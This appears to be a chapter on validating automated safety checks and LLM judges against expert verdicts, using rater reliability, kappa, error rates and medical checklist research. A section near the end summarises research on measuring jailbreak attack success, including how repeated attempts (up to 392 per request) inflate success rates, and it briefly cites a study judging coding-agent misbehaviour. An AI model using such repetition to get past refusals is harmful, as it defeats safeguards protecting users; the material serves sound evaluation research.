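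The developer may also want clinicians to mark separate items, since these help to explain a verdict. It should collect the holistic rating first, because a list of items directs clinicians' attention to what its author thought of. The separate marks can also be less independent than they seem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers by language models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer on eight qualities, including how severe any harm would be and how likely it was. Those two scores correlated at 0.91, which suggests that an overall sense of risk drove both.

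### Hiding the check's result

Clinicians should judge each reply without seeing the check's result or one another's verdicts. A clinician who sees "PASS" beside a reply may look for reasons to agree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade law examinations, reports that graders give grades closer to one they have already seen. If clinicians did the same, the developer would overestimate how well the check agrees with them.

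Experts also shouldn't know which model wrote the reply. Kiuchi and colleagues labelled their three counsellor set-ups Moon, Star and Sun and showed them in random order, but each label stood for the same set-up throughout the study. An expert who rated several groups of sessions could have noticed that Moon, for example, was usually good, and begun to expect it. New labels for each group would have prevented this.

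### Rating replies singly or in pairs

Experts can rate one reply at a time or choose the better of two. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, trace the argument for comparing pairs to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. In their study, lawyers' pairwise choices matched the intended order of quality far better than the lawyers' rubric scores did.

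Having experts compare pairs of replies suits a developer that wants to rank chatbots. It is less useful for checking pass or fail verdicts, because both replies may be dangerous. A clinician could prefer a reply that gives the emergency number in its last line over one that omits it, and still consider both inadequate. Nagl raises the same difficulty about examinations, where comparing scripts ranks them within a group but doesn't give any script a grade that would hold in a different group.

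One way round this is to compare every reply with an anchor, a reply that clinicians have agreed is barely adequate. Any reply they prefer to the anchor counts as adequate. Nagl notes that nobody has yet tested anchored comparisons that come with a reason for each requirement.

### How many experts should rate each reply

An expert's verdict on a reply depends partly on what other experts would also see in it and partly on that expert's own habits and mood. Klein and Hart measured both parts in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968). Sixteen American law schools set the same one-hour question in their contracts examinations, and the professor at each school sent in five answers. The professors then graded all 80 answers on a five-point scale. Nagl puts the number of graders at 17 and adds that they had no scoring guide.

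A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, measured as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the graders. The mean grade across all the professors had a reliability of 0.96.

The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two figures. Set the total variation in one professor's grades to 1. A share *r* comes from differences between answers that the professors all recognise, and the remaining 1 − *r* is individual. When *k* professors' grades are averaged, the shared part stays the same, but the individual parts partly cancel and their variation shrinks to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the mean, *R*, is the shared part divided by the new total:

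*R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For 17 professors, this gives (17 × 0.58) / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 / 10.28, or 0.96, as Klein and Hart found. With three professors, it would be 1.74 / 2.16, or about 0.81, so most of the gain comes from the first few graders. The single-rater figure for the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues was much lower, at 0.27 across all eight qualities.

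| Experts per output | Law professors | Psychiatrists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

On these figures, a developer would need eleven psychiatrists per answer to match the reliability of three law professors. It can't know whether its own experts are more like the psychiatrists or the law professors until at least two of them have rated some of the same answers.

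The right number of verdicts per reply also depends on what the developer wants to know. The developer needs several verdicts on a reply to decide whether that reply is a false pass. But if it wants to estimate the overall rate of false passes from 600 verdicts, it may learn more from 600 replies with one verdict each than from 200 replies with three, because the larger sample covers more kinds of reply. A sensible compromise is to have one clinician rate most replies and several rate a random subset.

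Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the experts share, such as a preference for long answers. In Klein and Hart's study, the professors' average grade correlated at 0.56 with answer length and at 0.25 with handwriting quality. Two laymen also graded the answers, and their average grade correlated at 0.63 with the professors'.

Longer answers may contain more law, so these correlations don't prove that the professors graded superficially. A follow-up, *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970), found that answers with high grades tended to discuss major issues and argue both sides. But the professors could have reached a reliability of 0.96 by consistently rewarding either legal analysis or length.

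### What physicians disagree about in HealthBench

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, offers a much larger body of expert verdicts. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by models, and 262 physicians wrote the rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark for Chinese medicine, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 rubric items, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each item is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should avoid. GPT-4.1 grades replies against the rubrics, and the points are added up.

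HealthBench's rubrics are themselves expert judgements. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark based on clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason why one item should count for more than another.

To test the LLM judge, OpenAI also had physicians mark replies against 34 items that recur across conversations, including one on emergency referral. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the physicians' 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one item. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

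Physicians marked items as met 77% of the time. Two people marking items at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases and agree in the other 65%. The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, which is better than chance, but only by about 13 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each judgement as 1 for met and 0 for not met. They estimated that differences in physicians' general strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation, and that the choice of rubric item accounted for 15.8%, because some items are easier to meet than others. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

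The 81.8% residual includes both disagreement and real differences between replies that meet an item and replies that don't, because the statistical model has no separate term for the reply. A rough calculation separates the two. A pair of judgements has a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match, and about 22% of pairs differed, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about the same case makes up about 60% of all the variation. Real differences between replies to the same item make up a little under a quarter.

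The small figure for physicians does mean that a few unusually harsh or lenient graders didn't cause the problem. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting the items might not help much either, since differences between items explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed in 25.8% of emergency referral cases, slightly more than average.

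Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate process, physicians had classified the conversations in 8,526 of the cases by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high with missing context or unclear wording as with no uncertainty. Real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that a reply should acknowledge an open question. A developer can reduce some disagreement by writing fuller test prompts that give, for example, the father's age and medical history. These facts should be in the prompt itself, because a clinician who knows more than the chatbot did will judge the chatbot unfairly. The developer should also keep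 some vague prompts, since asking for missing details is part of handling an emergency well. Even so, the classification of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The data can't show how much of the rest is principled. In 94.1% of cases there were only two graders, so when they disagreed there was no majority. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. Experts in other fields reverse earlier decisions too. For example, software maintainers reject human-written patches that their projects had already merged. A developer can measure this inconsistency with little extra work by giving each clinician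 some of the same replies again a few weeks later.

### Settling disagreement or keeping it

Researchers usually handle disagreement between experts by averaging their ratings or taking a majority vote. Both methods work well if the experts share a standard but apply it imperfectly. Jafari and colleagues found a case where psychiatrists didn't share one, even after practising with the rating scales together in a 90-minute session.

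One of the eight qualities was how clearly an answer set out the chatbot's limits. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews, Rater C explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives 3, which represents neither rater's view.

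Jafari and colleagues conclude that evaluators should preserve such disagreement. Their evidence is good on the chatbot's limits, where the interviews explain the scores, but three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession. The low reliability figure for that quality, 0.09, doesn't show that psychiatrists would fail to tell a dangerous answer from a safe one. When one rater gives nearly every answer the same score, reliability can be low because there is little variation on which raters could agree.

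The dispute over reminders is about what the construct includes, so the developer can settle it by deciding whether its claim requires a reminder. Other disputes are about facts. If one clinician overlooked the aching left arm in the daughter's message, a short discussion will probably resolve the disagreement. The developer should record the independent verdicts before any discussion, because otherwise it can't calculate reliability or tell whether the others just deferred to a senior colleague.

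Some disagreement will remain after both steps. Nagl recommends that evaluators accept a set of grades when several are defensible. He cites research in which LLM judges selected for their agreement with forced single labels performed up to 31% worse. For the emergency rule, the developer could count a pass as false only when all three clinicians reject the reply, and report split verdicts separately.

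A more cautious developer might count a reply as inadequate if even one clinician rejects it. This would catch more dangerous replies but also reject more adequate ones. If each of three clinicians independently rejects 5% of adequate replies by mistake, about 14% of adequate replies will receive at least one rejection. The developer should choose the rule before seeing the results, based on how it weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary correction.

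### Testing the reference standard indirectly

The developer has no set of known correct answers to check its verdicts against, however carefully it collects them. Yang and colleagues explain that every method of rating quality already assumes a definition of quality, so no method can provide a neutral standard for the others. They describe three indirect strategies that researchers have used instead.

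**Agreement between raters.** If experts who work separately reach the same verdicts, they are probably responding to something in the replies, but it may be a surface feature such as length. The same applies to repeated ratings by a model. Kiuchi and colleagues had four LLM evaluators score each counselling session three times. The reliability of a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, and all four evaluators rated overall quality 1.17 to 1.93 points above the experts' average on a five-point scale. Low agreement is more conclusive, because a check can't be tested well against verdicts that hardly agree with each other.

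**Outside outcomes.** The developer could find out whether users phoned for help and whether patients reached hospital in time, but these outcomes depend on more than the reply. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are against the client. The father might survive a bad reply because a neighbour called an ambulance, or die despite a good one. The effects of these other causes may even out over thousands of cases, but few developers can find out what happened to that many users.

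**Outputs built to differ in quality.** The developer could take a good reply, move the instruction to phone from the first line to the last, and see whether clinicians rate the new version lower. It knows which version should do worse because it made the change. However, this tests only the flaws the developer thought of, and its belief that the change matters is also a judgement. Artificial differences can also be too simple. Nagl criticises *JudgmentBench* for this because every aspect of a document improved or worsened together across its quality levels, whereas real answers differ in the issues they cover.

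Because the strategies have different weaknesses, a standard that does well under two strategies deserves more confidence than one that does very well under only one. For example, a panel of clinicians might agree with each other and also notice when an engineer moves the instruction to phone.

### When formulas beat experts

A sceptic could argue that experts are the wrong standard, because simple rules often outperform them. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this a central problem in applied psychology in 1954, a year before his paper with Cronbach on construct validity. He compared the clinical method, in which an expert informally weighs information about a person, with the mechanical method, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the information to produce a decision.

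Later reviews have also favored the mechanical method. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) reviewed 136 studies and found it almost always at least as accurate as the clinical method. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put its average advantage at about 10%, but found it substantially better in only 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

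The formulas can be simple. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), defended models with unoptimised weights. Howard Wainer likewise concluded that people combine information less well than a formula that gives every item equal weight. Such a formula sounds much like a rubric, which suggests that a crude additive score might be a better guide than a clinician's overall impression.

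One example from this literature is a particular problem for holistic ratings. Expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died, and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. These ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a statistical model based on the coded features did predict survival.

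Most safety evaluations lack the outcome data that this study had. The researchers knew how long each patient had lived, so they could fit the model to the survival times and score both the model and the doctors against them. The developer of the emergency rule usually has no record of what happened to users. When the rule and the clinicians disagree, the developer can't tell which is wrong, and so can't show that the rule beats the clinicians.

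In the prediction studies, human judgement sometimes served as the outcome. Dawes notes that the research Meehl reviewed included predictions of how university staff would rate graduate students. Those ratings were separate from both prediction methods. Likewise, a clinician's verdict on a chatbot's reply can't be both one of the methods being tested and the outcome used to test them.

The studies are also mainly about combining information. In *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove and Lloyd single out Meehl's distinction between gathering data and combining them. In the Hodgkin's study, a pathologist identified the features that the formula then used. A text search for the emergency number also does the gathering, and the evidence for formulas gives no reason to trust it to do that. Success in prediction also doesn't show that every quality is additive.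 A formula that adds up ten items can still score a thorough reply with no referral above a brief one that sends the father to hospital.

The objection therefore supports changing how developers use experts. They can ask clinicians to judge specific features of a reply, such as whether the instruction to phone is prominent and whether anything undermines it, and combine those judgements by a fixed rule. They should keep the clinicians' holistic ratings too. If a later study records which users phoned for help, developers can test the search, the combined judgements and the holistic ratings against that record. The holistic ratings may be the weakest predictor of the three.

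## Calculating how far the check and the experts diverge

The developer can compare the clinicians' verdicts with the check's results. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 emergency prompts, the text search scores every reply, and a panel of clinicians judges each reply without seeing its score. The table below shows invented results.

| | Clinicians find it adequate | Clinicians find it inadequate | Total |
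|---|---|---|---|
| **Check passes it** | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| **Check fails it** | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The check passes 80% of replies, and the experts rate 60% as adequate. The 20-point gap understates the check's errors, because the 40 false fails offset 40 of the 240 false passes. The check is wrong about 280 replies, or 28%.

| Figure | Calculation | Value | Question |
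|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (560 + 160) / 1,000 | 72% | How often do the check and the clinicians give the same verdict? |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 560 / 600 | 93.3% | How many adequate replies pass? |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 240 / 400 | 60% | How many inadequate replies pass? |
| Inadequate share of passes | 240 / 800 | 30% | How likely is it that a reply that passed is inadequate? |
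| Cohen's kappa | (0.72 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) | 0.36 | How far does agreement exceed chance? |
| Phi | (560 × 160 − 240 × 40) / √(800 × 200 × 600 × 400) | 0.41 | How closely do the two sets of verdicts vary together? |

The 60% and the 30% are easy to confuse. A developer who wants to know whether the check catches bad replies needs the 60%, which means the check misses most of them. Someone judging a particular reply, knowing only that it passed, needs the 30%.

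Clinicians will rarely have time to read all 1,000 replies. If they read 200 passes and all 200 fails, they can expect to find 60 false passes among 220 inadequate replies, which gives an FPR of only 27%. This is too low because the sample includes every failed reply but only a quarter of the passes. Counting each sampled pass four times brings the FPR back to 60%. The 95% margin of error depends on how many inadequate replies the clinicians find. It is about 5 percentage points either way with 400 and about 15 with 40.

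### Why raw agreement misleads

A broken program that passed every reply would agree with the clinicians 60% of the time, so agreement of 72% is less impressive than it may sound. If 95% of the replies were adequate, the broken program would reach 95% agreement without catching any inadequate ones. *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, gives a similar example of an observer who always answers "No" and agrees with a colleague 80% of the time, because the colleague answers "No" in 80% of the cases.

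Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If the check still passed 80% of replies and the clinicians approved 60%, but their verdicts were unrelated, both would approve 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of replies and both would reject 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%. Chance agreement is therefore 56%, and perfect agreement would be 44 points higher. The check's actual agreement, 72%, is 16 points above chance, so its kappa is 16/44, or 0.36, compared with zero for the broken program.

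Correcting for chance can greatly reduce measured agreement. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stages at which models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed in commercial recommendation tasks. The stages matched in 95.1% of 7,763 cases. But about 96% of each company's failures came at the first stage, so chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.29.

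Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of verdicts, with a pass or an adequate reply coded as 1 and anything else as 0. It is slightly higher than kappa here because kappa also counts the difference between the pass rate and the adequacy rate as disagreement.

Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common inadequate replies are. Suppose the same check, with the same TPR and FPR, scores a better chatbot that gives 950 adequate replies in 1,000. About 887 of the adequate replies pass, and so do 30 of the 50 inadequate ones. Raw agreement rises from 72% to 91% while kappa falls from 0.36 to 0.25, even though the check is just as good at telling adequate replies from inadequate ones.

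Safety violations are often rare enough for this to matter. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators who looked for misbehaviour by coding agents. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 for violations involving file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rarer kinds. The paper attributes the low figures largely to rarity, since raw agreement was high. But kappa is negative only when a judge flags real violations less often than it flags outputs without violations. With so few violations, that could be chance, but the result still provides no evidence that the judge can find them.

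An overall kappa can also hide differences between rubric items. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026) tested three LLM judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but kappas for individual items ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

### Allowing for unreliable experts

Some of the divergence comes from the clinicians. If they would change some of their verdicts on a second reading, even a perfect check couldn't match them every time. Random errors like these usually pull a correlation towards zero. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula that estimates the correlation without them:

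corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the check × reliability of the panel)

A text search always gives the same result, so its reliability is 1. If the panel's reliability is 0.70, the correction raises the correlation from 0.41 to 0.41 / √0.70, or about 0.49. Even a flawless check could be expected to correlate with this panel at no more than √0.70, or about 0.84. The clinicians' inconsistency explains only a small part of the shortfall.

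*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applied the correction to a model that estimates how safe streets look to pedestrians. Its estimates correlated at 0.262 with people's ratings, and inconsistency in those ratings lowered the ceiling to 0.737. Dividing 0.262 by 0.737 gives 0.355, which is still low.

The correction becomes unstable when reliability is very low. In an audit of LLM judges that rate occupations, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimated the reliability of the average human ratings at 0.093, which implies a ceiling of about 0.30. The paper's interval for the correlation between half-samples of raters corresponds to reliabilities from about 0.02 to 0.16. Over that range, correcting an observed correlation of 0.10 could give anything from 0.25 to 0.71.

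Developers sometimes use agreement between two experts as the target for a check, as OpenAI did when it compared HealthBench's judge with physicians. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that this target is too low when raters make many errors. If two graders' marks correlate at 0.50, a perfect check should correlate at about 0.71 with either grader, because the check's own marks would contain no errors. An LLM judge that matches the agreement between experts may still have plenty of room to improve.

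With pass-or-fail data, the corrected figure of 0.49 is only a rough guide. Spearman's formula assumes that errors are unrelated to a reply's true quality. But a clinician can misjudge an adequate reply only by calling it inadequate, so the direction of the error depends on the reply's true quality. The formula also assumes that the clinicians' errors are unrelated to the check's. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that errors can raise a correlation as well as lower it. If the clinicians and an LLM judge both favour long replies, the observed correlation may already be too high, and the correction will raise it further.

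With 800 passes and only 600 adequate replies, at least 200 inadequate replies must pass, so phi can't exceed 0.61 even if every adequate reply passes. *Directional nature of the product–moment correlation coefficient and some consequences* describes a correction that divides an observed correlation by the maximum possible, which here would turn 0.41 into 0.67. That would overstate how well the check agrees with the experts, because the 200 surplus passes are part of its error. The developer should report the uncorrected 0.41 and the panel's reliability, and label 0.49 as an approximation.

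### How errors turn adequacy into a pass rate

The TPR and FPR explain how a chatbot with 60% adequacy gets an 80% pass rate. Adequate replies pass at one rate and inadequate replies at the other:

pass rate = TPR × adequacy + FPR × (1 − adequacy)

For the invented table, the pass rate is 0.933 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80. If every reply were inadequate, the pass rate would still be 60%, and if every reply were adequate, it would be 93.3%. Any chatbot with these error rates has a pass rate between these two figures, so a 15-point improvement in adequacy raises the pass rate by only 5 points.

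The pass rate can also be too low. With these error rates, false passes and false fails balance when adequacy is 90%. The pass rate overstates adequacy below that level and understates it above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, whose errors balance at 75%.

The difference this check measures between two models is the real difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is one third here. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends choosing judges by TPR − FPR or an equivalent measure. In its example, two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 outputs, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 and wrongly flagged 133 other outputs, while Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher raw accuracy (90% to 85%),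 but A has the larger TPR − FPR (0.61 to 0.49), so A is better for comparing models. B could still be the better choice if each false alarm were expensive to investigate.

Lee and colleagues also rearrange the formula to estimate adequacy, using a small sample with human labels to find the error rates:

adequacy = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.933 − 0.60), or 60%, as it should. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in the FPR. An FPR of 55% in the sample would give an estimated adequacy of 65%, and an FPR of 65% would give 53%.

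Rearranging the calculation can't correct for a check that misses nearly all failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an LLM judge for agents that carry out transactions detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. When such a judge reports no failures, its result can't put a limit on the true failure rate without separate human verdicts.

### When the worse model gets the higher score

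If a check has the same error rates for every model, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, a large enough test will rank the models correctly. But the error rates can differ between models even when the check stays the same, because models make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose model A is the chatbot from the invented table, and model B is a competitor that ends most of its medical replies with the emergency number.

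| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 60% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.933 | 0.95 |
| FPR | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Passes from adequate replies | 56% | 47.5% |
| Passes from inadequate replies | 24% | 40% |
| **Pass rate** | **80%** | **87.5%** |

B gives more inadequate replies than A but has the higher pass rate. With A's error rates, B would have passed 76.7% of the time and ranked second.

Correcting B's pass rate with error rates measured on A makes the comparison worse. B's estimated adequacy would be (0.875 − 0.60) / 0.333, or 82.5%, so its false lead over A would grow from 7.5 to 22.5 points.

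Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found both effects in real data. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions with known answers, but the raw verdicts of two LLM judges made it appear 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, these deficits grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model in the same formula removed the false certainty, but the margins of error were then too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and weakening the claim when those rates differ.

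### Comparing attacks on AI models

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft apply this reasoning to safety tests. Their main example is jailbreaking, which means trying to get a model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides the attack worked. Here, a positive is a harmful response, so the TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge recognises, and the FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags.

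Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both give harmful responses to half of the requests. The judge is 80% accurate on each system, but the expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%. This implies that the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The second system looks more dangerous only because the judge is more likely to flag its responses, whether or not they are harmful. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

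Chouldechova and colleagues also point to published results where the judge may have affected the conclusion. In one jailbreaking study, both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified a safe type of response as harmful. Such responses were common from Claude 2.1 but rare from other models. In the same study, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge, which reverses the order. They recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

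Even a perfect judge wouldn't make every comparison fair. One study reported an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had one. An attack that works only 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. To show how much repetition matters, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with a setting that makes its responses more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests.

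Some of those requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities and considered only one a clear violation. A model that answers the other nine may raise the attack success rate without doing anything unsafe.

### Reading the disagreements

The error rates don't explain why a check fails, so someone has to read the replies. The developer could take a random sample of 60 of the 240 false passes, together with all 40 false fails, and ask two people to sort them independently by cause. The counts below are invented.

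| Cause | Example | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rubric item | The reply gives the number, but no item requires it to tell the reader to phone at once | 27 | 0 |
| Credit for surface features | The only mention of the number is in a standard footer | 18 | 0 |
| Item wrongly applied | The search misses "Get an ambulance right now", or finds "911" inside a longer number | 3 | 34 |
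| Expert error | The clinician overlooked the opening instruction or a symptom in the prompt | 12 | 6 |

The developer can add a missing item and broaden the search terms fairly easily. Credit for surface features is harder to remove, especially with an LLM judge. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) studied judges that compare a plain answer with one that appears to contain citations. It found that strong instructions to discount presentation can push a judge towards abstaining, which is also a fault. Some replies will fit two categories, so the sorters need a rule for choosing the main cause.

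Random sampling lets the developer estimate how common each cause is. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) instead selected the cases where human and LLM ratings differed most, and examined the original text, the model's interpretation and the judge's explanation together. Selecting cases this way is good for discovering kinds of failure, but those cases may not be typical.

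Expert error is a bigger problem when inadequate replies are rare. The better chatbot gives 950 adequate replies in 1,000, and the check passes 887 of these along with 30 inadequate replies. If the clinicians wrongly reject 5% of the 887 adequate replies, they will add about 44 apparent false passes to the 30 real ones, so most of the recorded false passes will be the clinicians' mistakes.

The developer shouldn't decide alone that a clinician was wrong, since it has an interest in the result. Other clinicians should judge the reply without knowing either earlier verdict. They should also judge some replies on which the check and the first panel agreed. If they review only the disagreements, any verdict they change will raise agreement with the check.

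### Testing known skill and irrelevant edits

A developer can also test the check without asking experts to judge every reply, for example by seeing whether scores rise with the writers' known skill. Emergency physicians, medical students and people with no medical training could write replies to the same 100 prompts. If the physicians pass no more often than the untrained writers, the check is probably not measuring safe handling.

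A rising score is weaker evidence, because skilled writers may differ in ways other than skill. If physicians write longer replies, a check that merely scores longer replies higher will also give them higher scores. The developer can reduce this problem by setting a word limit for everyone or comparing replies of similar length.

The other method is to make an edit that shouldn't matter and see whether the result changes. *Intervention*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, says that formatting may affect scores for reasons unrelated to ability, and recommends changing one thing while holding the rest fixed. The developer could turn bullet points into sentences or replace "phone" with "call". A clinician should first confirm that the edit doesn't matter, since moving an urgent instruction into a long paragraph could make it easier to miss.

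The developer should count changed verdicts as well as compare pass rates. If 15 of 200 replies go from pass to fail and another 15 go from fail to pass, the pass rate stays the same even though 15% of the verdicts have changed. An LLM judge would change some verdicts anyway if it scored the same text twice. The developer therefore needs to run the judge again on the unedited replies and count only the changes beyond the number that occur in this rerun as an effect of the edit.

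## Checklist scores and clinicians' ratings in medicine

Medical educators have spent decades testing whether checklist scores rise with skill. Much of their evidence comes from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Harden and Gleeson introduced in 1979. Candidates move between rooms called stations and carry out a task in each, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient. The examiner usually ticks off a list of actions and also gives a global rating of the performance as a whole. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* explains that a panel of experts draws up the checklist by agreeing on the essential actions, whereas the global rating doesn't depend on any particular action.

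Every station therefore allows a comparison between a rule check and an expert's judgment. *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs* (Pell, Homer and Fuller, 2015) gives the results for 230 students at one station of a British medical school's examination.

| | Examiner gives at least a clear pass | Examiner gives a borderline or fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
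| **Passes the checklist** | 166 | 26 | 192 |
| **Fails the checklist** | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| **Total** | 175 | 55 | 230 |

The two results agree for 85% of students, with a kappa of 0.53. If the examiners' grades are the reference standard and borderline grades count as inadequate, the checklist passed 95% of the adequate performances and 47% of the inadequate ones. However, none of its 26 false passes was serious, because all 26 students had borderline grades. The checklist failed all seven students the examiners clearly failed.

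These figures probably make the checklist look better than it is, because the same examiner produced both results and the school calculated the checklist's pass mark from the examiners' grades. Even so, Pell and colleagues found problems in 15–20% of stations over four years. At these stations, either the two results differed substantially, or the checklist passed far more of the borderline students than it failed, or far fewer. Pell and colleagues suggest that examiners sometimes notice unsafe or unprofessional behaviour that the checklist doesn't cover. At another station the pattern was reversed, with 25 false fails and 8 false passes.

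### Do experienced doctors score worse?

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) is the best-known evidence against checklists. It compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on placement), 14 family practice residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each participant conducted two 15-minute interviews with actors playing patients. The family physicians received the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

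The usual explanation is that experts skip steps. An experienced doctor may suspect the right diagnosis after a few answers and then ask only the questions that would confirm it or rule it out. A student who doesn't yet know which questions matter asks them all and gets a point for each. An emergency physician who heard about the father's chest pressure, sweating and aching arm might tell the daughter to phone for an ambulance without asking about his diet, and would lose a point on a checklist that included it.

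Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, looked for the difference directly by filming interviews by groups of the same sizes and classifying every utterance. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the family physicians'. The rest included empathic comments, information and summaries. The groups differed significantly only in how they used summary statements, which gives the explanation limited support. Experts seemed to organise their interviews differently, but too subtly for the researchers to capture by counting utterances.

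The 1999 result shows that checklist scores can fall as experience rises, but 42 participants and two interviews are too few to establish how often this happens. Wood and Pugh point out that both interviews were psychiatric. Such interviews may depend more than most on how a doctor follows up an answer. Two unusually poor checklists could also have produced the same result.

Wood and Pugh re-examined the question in 2019 with a much broader set of tasks, analysing 27 stations from three sittings of an internal medicine examination that residents took in their first to fourth years of training. Global ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not in only one station. Both rose equally in 13 stations, and the other 13 fitted neither pattern. Wood and Pugh conclude that checklists can capture growing expertise and that examiners should choose a format to suit the examination's purpose.

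This is better evidence about residents, but it doesn't fully refute the 1999 study, because fourth-year residents are still in training and doctors may commonly skip steps only after years of practice. The two findings are compatible if checklist scores rise while doctors are learning a routine and fall once they can safely depart from it.

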